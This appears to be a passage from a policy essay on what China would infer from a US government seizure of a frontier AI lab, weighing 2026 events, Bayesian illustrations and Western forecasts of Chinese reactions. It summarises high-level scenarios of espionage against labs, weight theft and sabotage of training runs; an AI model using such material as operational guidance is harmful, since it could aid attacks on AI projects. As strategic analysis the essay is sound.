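The Cairo Review essay on nationalization, published in June, argued that Beijing was unlikely to see the suspension as mainly a dispute about safety. It predicted that the suspension would instead reinforce a Chinese belief that the leading American labs belong to a national security system, together with cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials. The essay argued that labs had strengthened this belief by comparing their products to nuclear weapons, since people who assume that companies speak for the state will hear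 such comparisons as official policy. But it cites no Chinese source for its prediction.

Some Chinese commentary bears it out. Wallstreetcn's headline called the American idea of turning frontier models into weapons "昭然若揭" (plain for all to see), though the article mostly repeats Bloomberg's report and Anthropic's objections. Huxiu's *美国出口管制首次针对AI模型* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, compares the order to controls on enriched uranium. Uranium ore is common and becomes dangerous only when concentrated. The writer argues that coding and planning skills are similarly harmless while scattered among many engineers, but alarm the state once one model combines them. He expects governments to set capability thresholds for new models and require official reviews before release, and thinks foreign companies will turn to open models, even weaker ones, because Washington cannot switch them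 off.

Three days later, Huxiu's *美国政府强制关停Anthropic Claude Fable 5* (2026) gave nearly the opposite account on the same site, attributing the order to wounded pride. In its account, officials lost patience with Amodei after three phone calls totaling 75 minutes, in which he kept explaining why the problem was minor. The essay relies on American critics, including Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department official, who argued that the rule Lutnick cited covers goods, not online services, and applies only to certain countries. It portrays the government as too disorganized and emotional to have a plan for the labs.

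The official reaction was quieter. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported the end of the controls in a few factual paragraphs without comment. The China Daily article by Wang and Zhang did complain about the suspension, but it made the usual charge of containment, that Washington was shutting other countries out of AI. Chinese labs had also faced restrictions before the government acted. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reported that Anthropic's own limits on Fable 5 already looked "targeted at Chinese AI labs".

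The Cairo Review's prediction is thus partly right about Chinese commentators but untested for Chinese leaders. Both Huxiu essays are reprints from popular accounts on the messaging service WeChat, and neither is by a government adviser. The accounts' writers need readers, so they have some reason to prefer a dramatic explanation.

A careful Chinese analyst would also notice a weakness in the prediction. If the labs had already belonged to a national security system, the administration would not have had to plead with Anthropic to delay Fable 5, fail, and then threaten it with prosecution. Anthropic would have postponed the release quietly. The public quarrel was evidence that Anthropic made its own decisions until 12 June, and that the state could overrule it within hours. The promises Anthropic made afterwards brought it closer to the system the essay describes.

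### The dialogue with Beijing

In June, Washington had no standing channel for explaining the order's purpose to China. The two governments had discussed a dialogue on AI at the presidents' summit in Beijing in May, primarily because of Mythos, according to the Cairo Review. The Review expected little from the talks. It predicted that American officials would insist that cooperation on safety must not become a transfer of technology, while Chinese officials would insist that safety must not become an excuse for containment. It also considered it politically impossible to share even a defensive version of Mythos with China.

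The presidents planned to meet again on 24 September. Shortly before the meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). After the summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November.

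The two governments did not fully agree on a name for their dialogue. The United States said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", but China's statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term. Chinese leaders avoided adopting a word that might have implied an early date for AGI.

The dialogue could help with a seizure in a limited way. An assurance that a takeover had nothing to do with China would be easy to give, and Beijing would expect to hear it whether or not it was true. American officials could make it more credible by adding facts that China can check, such as the terms of a financial rescue or a commitment to keep selling the lab's models abroad. The incident channel might be useful for its speed. Within two days of the June order, several unofficial explanations were circulating, and a Chinese official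 briefing his superiors that weekend would have had to choose among them.

A private explanation also puts less pressure on Chinese leaders. If they hear Washington's reasons before the press does, they have time to decide on a response before others expect one.

### Does gradual control use up the information?

If Washington took over a lab after a year of such measures, Beijing would already know some of what it might otherwise have learned from the takeover. How much it would already know depends on the belief in question.

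Suppose, for illustration, that in May a Chinese analyst gave a 60% probability to the claim that Washington will overrule a lab when it sees a security threat, and that the suspension was four times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. The suspension would raise his estimate to 86%, and a later seizure with the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 96%. The seizure would therefore add ten percentage points, compared with 26 if the suspension had not happened.

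The 2026 measures revealed very little about when Washington expected AGI, because they were about hacking, contracts and audits. An analyst who gave a 20% chance that Washington expected AGI soon had no strong reason to change that estimate after the Fable 5 order. He could still learn a good deal from the seizure of a lab, although the earlier measures might affect how much.

They might make him learn less from a seizure. If the government gets used to intervening in labs, it becomes more likely to seize one for ordinary reasons, such as a quarrel with an executive or a security scare. That lowers the likelihood ratio, just as the prospect of a financial rescue would.

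But the softer measures also worked, which would make a seizure stronger evidence that Washington expects AGI soon. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the day it received the letter, promised early access to its next models and reportedly supplied engineers to the NSA. A government that can get all this from a private company has less reason to confiscate one. The Cairo Review expects outright nationalization to become a serious option only after lesser forms of control have failed or a crisis has struck. In the earlier illustration, the yearly chance of a seizure was 8% if Washington expected AGI soon and 2% if it did not. If the 2% fell to 1% and the 8% did not change, a seizure would raise the analyst's estimate that Washington expects AGI soon from 20% to 67%, rather than to 50%.

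Which effect is stronger depends on the lab and the circumstances. The softer measures do nothing for a lab that is running out of money, so they would not make a rescue more surprising. They would make it much harder to explain why the government had seized a solvent lab that was already cooperating. In 2026 the government still lacked the power to decide what such a lab's researchers worked on and whether they published it, and a Chinese analyst would have to ask why Washington suddenly wanted that power.

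## What an actual seizure would add to Beijing's beliefs

During 2026 Washington threatened a lab, blacklisted it and forced it to withdraw its newest models, but the lab remained a private company. A takeover would go further, though how much Beijing learned would depend on the form it took. US officials might buy shares, order a lab to hand over a model, or take command of the whole company and classify its research.

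### Shares, orders and classified research

In July 2026 Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. According to *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'* (2026), populists on the left and right welcomed the idea, as did the companies. Bloomberg objected that it would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with an interest in profit, and that cronyism would follow. This was mostly an argument about who should make money from AI, so a Chinese analyst would learn very little about American plans for China from any resulting purchase.

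Beijing might learn something from the price. In November the stock market valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion, so a tenth of the company would have cost about $200 billion. A government that paid that much would evidently believe in the company's future, but so did everyone else who bought shares that week. Beijing would learn even less from shares that a company gave away, as Altman discussed doing with 5% of OpenAI, because they would cost Washington nothing. Neither deal would be a seizure if the owners accepted it freely.

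An order compelling access to an existing model would tell Beijing more about military use than about AGI timelines. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will demand guaranteed access, and the power to override a company, once frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting, logistics or early warning. Such an order would therefore suggest that some agency could no longer do without the model, but the military could need it for current operations whatever it believed about AGI. An order for a model still in training, or for a lab's methods of automating its own research, would be better evidence about timelines, since most of their value lies in the future. But Beijing might not hear of such an order for months, because the government could classify it and the company might prefer not to sue.

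A full takeover with classified research would make some motives less likely. A government that wanted the profits would keep selling the models, and one that wanted to share the technology with the public would be unlikely to classify it. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington had acted for security reasons. But the Cairo Review lists several security reasons that might lead to outright nationalization: a model at or near superintelligence, a catastrophic cyber or biological incident, a major military crisis, a loss of the state's ability to see what the labs are doing, and a geopolitical shock. Only the first is directly about AI timelines.

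The table below compares the three versions. The last column assumes an analyst who starts with a 20% probability that Washington expects AGI soon. The likelihood ratios are illustrative.

| Version | American intent | Military character | Timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Almost nothing new, since the usual motives are money and fairness | Little, unless a defence official gets a vote or a veto | Ratio of 1.1, from 20% to about 22% |
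| Compelled access to an existing model | An urgent use for the model, possibly against China | Which agencies depend on the model, if the order becomes public | Ratio of 1.2, from 20% to about 23% |
| Full takeover with classified research | A wish to keep the research from others, for reasons that remain unclear | Officials regard the research as sensitive, as well as the products | Ratio of 1.5, from 20% to about 27% |

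A full takeover is so drastic that 1.5 may look low, and one side of the debate would put the figure much higher.

### The case that Beijing would learn little

Beijing already had ample evidence of American hostility. In March 2025, Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* summed up Washington's logic as "China must not lead." Chinese readers could find support for this in American journalism. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials about AI came back to China. The Cairo Review adds that a former NSA director had joined OpenAI's board, and that the Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make the labs report on their models.

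One reader made a similar argument in an online reply to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which contends that an open American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. He said the paper had overlooked the option of racing while being able to deny it. He thought both countries were already doing this and had not gone to war. His American examples included trusted people on company boards, military contracts for purposes that were not openly offensive, meetings between lab heads and the head of government, and a national body to monitor AI progress.

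Most of these things have ordinary explanations. Companies like military contracts because they pay well, and presidents meet the heads of large companies in every industry. But an analyst in Beijing who already suspected a hidden race would count them as evidence of one, and would see an official takeover as a formality.

China's conduct also suggests that it has not been waiting for a seizure. The Berlin research institute MERICS describes a Chinese infrastructure megaproject, partly a response to American chip controls, that has led to several efforts to organize the country's scarce computing resources for training models, one of them led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Americans who favour racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, a takeover could change little in Chinese policy.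 But that claim is hard to reconcile with Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy, and the megaproject shows only that China wants computing power.

None of this touches timelines, because an official can be certain that Washington is hostile and still have no idea when it expects AGI.

The argument also overlooks the difference between private assumptions and public facts. The Cairo Review observes that American analysts often regard China's labs as nationalized in all but name, although it finds no evidence that the labs have been deeply involved in China's military industry. If Beijing confiscated DeepSeek, those analysts could truthfully say they had learned nothing, but Congress would still hold hearings because members could no longer avoid taking a position. Similarly, a public seizure of an American lab would turn Chinese officials' private assumption into common knowledge,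 and a minister without a proposal would look negligent.

Deniability has been useful to both governments. As long as Washington could say that the labs were private companies, Beijing could criticize them without having to respond as it would to an American weapons programme. A takeover would remove that excuse.

Beijing would have some control over how public a seizure became in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined what Chinese outlets and personal accounts published in the first few days after *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about superintelligence, appeared in April 2025. Many left out China, the fictional Chinese company in the story and the race between the two countries. The authorities could similarly have newspapers treat a takeover as a business story, which would spare them some of the public pressure to respond. They could not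 keep it from senior officials, whose expectations of one another matter more than public pressure.

### The case that Beijing would learn a great deal

The opposing argument starts from the reasons Chinese officials have to distrust the labs. In its paper on AI leadership, Anthropic says it expects transformative AI by 2028. The same paper favours tighter export controls, and the forecast helps make the case for them, so a Chinese reader can dismiss it as lobbying.

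Many ordinary Chinese seem to find the American boom funny. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) describes parodies that circulated after the November midterms. One was a fake AP report in which the Democrats declared that data centres were for computing, not speculation, echoing Xi's slogan about houses. Another was a Mao-era propaganda poster that denounced the "Great AI Bubble" and cast Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a new Gang of Four. The jokes don't show what the Politburo believes, but they do show that many people in China think the labs are exaggerating.

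A takeover would be much harder for Beijing to dismiss, because Washington would hardly drive away investors and researchers just to advertise a lab's products. US officials may also have seen a new model early, under the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June. If Washington seized a lab a few weeks after such a preview, it would have acted on evidence that Chinese engineers and stock market investors did not have.

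Beijing takes some of what the labs say seriously. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that officials who champion open AI abroad privately fear Mythos, a closed American model they cannot use. But they fear what Mythos can do now, so Beijing could still learn something new about the labs' forecasts from a seizure.

A seizure could add much less to Beijing's beliefs if other causes were nearly as likely. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that a feud can lead officials to threaten extreme measures against a company whose technology they admire. A government might also rescue a failing lab to protect jobs and pension funds, and people who dismiss AI as a bubble would readily believe that explanation. Any president would face demands to take charge if a lab's model caused a serious accident.

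Suppose the chance of a full takeover in a given year is 6% if Washington expects AGI soon and 4% if it does not, because a feud, rescue or accident could lead to one either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance that Washington expects AGI soon, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 1.5 to 4 after a takeover, which is about 27%. A colleague who began at 50% would move to 60%, and one who began at 5% would move to about 7%. None of them could be sure from the takeover that Washington expects AGI soon, but all would have some reason to investigate further.

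A ratio of 1.5 assumes that Beijing cannot tell which explanation is right, but the details of the act could make that clearer. If Washington took over every leading lab at once, a quarrel with one executive or one company's debts would no longer explain it. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines something close to this in one of its endings, where the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing the leader and sells most of their computing power to the leader. A government with an ordinary grievance would have little reason to do that, so the ratio for such an act could easily be several times higher.

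Even then, Chinese analysts would only have learned what American officials believe. The officials could be wrong, and China's own engineers are close enough to the frontier to say so. Analysts on both sides also tend to read evidence selectively. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans anxious about losing a race focus on evidence that confirms their fear of China, and mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the overall picture. A frightened analyst in Beijing could make the same mistakes about a takeover, treating a presidential decision as a technical result.

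### What Beijing could no longer see

If the government took over a lab and classified its research, Beijing would also lose much of what it now learns from the lab's publications and released models. Spying on the labs may also be easy at present. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that a single unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) treats the labs as probably already penetrated by China and other powers.

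Once officials stopped the publications and withdrew the models from sale, Chinese estimates of the lab's ability would become less certain every month. If an analyst knew that some measure of that ability had been doubling every four to seven months, then after a year without new information it could have grown anywhere from about 3-fold to 8-fold, and after two years from about 11-fold to 64-fold. War planners usually have to plan for the top of the range, which could become alarming even if nothing alarming had happened inside the lab.

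Beijing might become slightly more confident that Washington took AGI seriously and much less confident about how close the lab had come. In his wartime letter to Stalin, Flyorov inferred secret nuclear weapons work abroad from the absence of fission articles in foreign journals. The sudden silence of a famous company would prompt many more such letters.

Several things would limit the loss. The other labs would go on publishing unless Washington classified their work too, and a seized lab would still need enormous amounts of electricity, chips and construction, which Katzke and Futerman think would make a superintelligence project very hard to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data centre components, many of which could be compromised, and seizing a lab would not replace them.

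Government custody would not stop Chinese hackers. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission that they targeted the US government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago in the attacks known as Titan Rain. In Operation Aurora in 2009, they stole intellectual property from American technology companies. During the Obama years, Americans hoped that China would give up this second kind of theft and limit itself to targets the United States considered legitimate. Seizing a lab would make it a legitimate target in this sense, since governments expect to spy on each other's secret programmes.

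Departing researchers might also take knowledge of the lab's work to China. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the top researchers on any American crash project would have to be Chinese nationals. Many of them could not get security clearances, or would not want them, and some would go home. They would be legally bound to keep their former employer's secrets, but they would still know which methods had worked. In the first months after a takeover, Beijing might therefore learn more about the lab's past research and less about its current work.

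A government that controls a lab can also offer foreign inspections in a negotiation, which a private lab cannot easily do. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this kind of transparency, including AI systems that would examine a facility's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative. But if Washington had just classified everything to keep it from China, it would be unlikely to agree to inspections, at least at first.

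### How Western writers expect China to react

Several Western writers have predicted what China would do about a large American AI project, though few have considered a seizure on its own.

The earliest influential forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and would decide to have one. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and he warned that China "isn't at all out of the game yet", in a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes as a fair statement of the case for racing. He thought that once Chinese leaders took AGI seriously, they would make an extraordinary effort to catch up by spying and by rapidly building power plants and data centres. He proposed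 that the United States build a clear lead and then offer China a deal, partly to avoid a last desperate attempt to sabotage the American project.

Katzke and Futerman accept his assumption about military advantage but draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, they argue, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might then attack data centres or chip plants before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Spying might prevent this, because a rival that could steal the research could keep pace without fighting, so security strict enough to stop the theft would make an attack more tempting.

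Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, be deceived about US progress, or believe they were likely enough to win the race themselves. They rule out the first because the United States would have no need to race if its rivals were unaware. Yet Beijing's public record suggests that China's leaders were roughly in that position in 2026, interested in AI but doubtful about AGI. A takeover could change their minds. If so, the danger Katzke and Futerman describe would depend heavily on how much Beijing learned from it.

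Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage before war. They describe a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, easy to see by satellite, and write that "China would not sit idle". Spies would identify the targets, and insiders or hackers would quietly spoil the training runs. A state would consider open cyberattacks or missiles only if that failed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. In one of their examples, the American project stays ahead of China and under control but never reaches superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

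Their plan for stability requires each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage, and to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. A takeover would make the two harder to tell apart. A commercial lab's data centres support research but also serve paying customers, who are easy to observe. If the government cut off the customers, an outsider would have to assume that all the remaining computing was for research.

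Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more cautious. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, presents the piece as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. Its best guess is that merging all Western AGI work into one project would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal model weights. The weights would be harder to steal but more worth stealing, and Forethought does not know which effect would be larger. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

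*AI 2027* has China move first. In mid-2026, with much less computing power than the Americans, the Chinese leader commits fully to AI and brings the country's researchers and chips together in one state zone. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American company's best model, and only then does Washington post military and intelligence staff to the company to protect it. The leader has worked out from the technology itself that he is losing, so he acts without an American takeover to prompt him. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, asks what China would do if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months ahead. He thinks China might accept defeat or strike American data centres, and that in the best case the prospect would lead both sides to a deal.

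All these writers agree that China would accelerate, steal or sabotage, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They read and cite one another, none of them relies on Chinese officials, and nearly all assume that Beijing would believe in superintelligence as firmly as they do. They are also predicting China's reaction to an all-out project, which the government would not have started just by seizing one lab over a contract dispute.

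The Cairo Review's forecast starts from Chinese institutions and is much less dramatic. Perhaps the most important condition under which it thinks Beijing would take harder control of its own labs is evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose incentives differed from the state's. Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access, control over who gets computing power and limits on foreign use before any confiscation. A US government takeover of a lab would look like that kind of evidence, so Chinese companies might feel the effects well before any American data centre did. Tighter regulation seems the likelier early response because it would take little effort, could be reversed and is already within the ministries' power.

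The closest thing to an experiment is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions. Katzke and Futerman cite its finding that players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' explanation is that, without an earlier treaty on each state's autonomy, the losing side could see the deployment of radically transformative AI as a threat to its existence.

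The result supports the idea that fear of losing can make people reckless, but we can learn little from it about a seizure. The conflicts happened when the technology was ready or nearly so. Players also know from the rules that transformative AI is possible, while a Chinese leader watching a takeover would be trying to work out whether it is. Nor do players risk losing real cities. *AI 2027* also drew on tabletop exercises, and it was just as hard to learn from them how Chinese leaders would act.

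### Who in Beijing would change their minds

Different parts of a government can judge an adversary differently, so there is no single probability to revise. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, studies how they judge an adversary's intentions. It uses archives and intelligence reports from three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the US view of the Soviet Union under Carter and during Reagan's second term.

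She found that leaders relied on vivid evidence, above all their personal impressions of the other side's leaders, and on the theories they already held, while intelligence services concentrated on what they were trained to count, usually the adversary's weapons. Neither group responded to costly actions as consistently as a theory like Fearon's would suggest. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 was an extremely costly signal, and Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. But his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, already distrusted Moscow, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not conclude from the invasion that the Soviet Union had a general plan of expansion.

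If Chinese leaders behave similarly, Xi would interpret a takeover largely through what he thinks of Trump, whom he met three times between October 2025 and September 2026. Xi has watched Trump take a stake in Intel and negotiate a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, so he might most naturally conclude that Trump wanted a piece of a valuable company. That would barely change his view of American AI timelines. He could draw the opposite conclusion from the same takeover if someone else were president, or if Trump had privately said something about superintelligence at their last meeting.

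The Ministry of State Security and the PLA's intelligence staff would probably be more interested in the lab's data centres, staff and contracts than in the president's motives. A change of ownership would not give the lab any more chips. But if the lab stopped publishing system cards and releasing models, these services would know much less about its capabilities, and an agency that cannot measure a threat has good reason to report that it may be growing. They could therefore become more alarmed without changing their view of Washington's intentions.

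How soon Washington expects AGI matters less to the economic ministries. They plan to put AI into factories, hospitals and local government, which would make sense whether Washington expected AGI in two years or in twenty. They might even see an opportunity if foreign customers who had lost access to an American model turned to Chinese ones.

The Chinese scientists and companies already arguing for an AGI project would be the most eager to respond to a takeover. It would give them a reason to ask again, as foreign competition did for the four scientists who wrote the 863 letter. Whether they succeeded would depend on whether Xi gave more weight to their argument or to his own impression of Trump.

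Applying Yarhi-Milo's findings to China involves some guesswork. The governments she studied were democracies whose ministers could disagree with the leader in writing and keep their jobs, and their archives are now open. Chen Yixin owes his position as security minister to the Party leadership, and he may shape his reports to fit what he thinks Xi already believes. If he does, it would be hard to separate the services' alarm from Xi's own theory, and how much a takeover changed Beijing's beliefs would depend on a judgment Xi had made before it happened.
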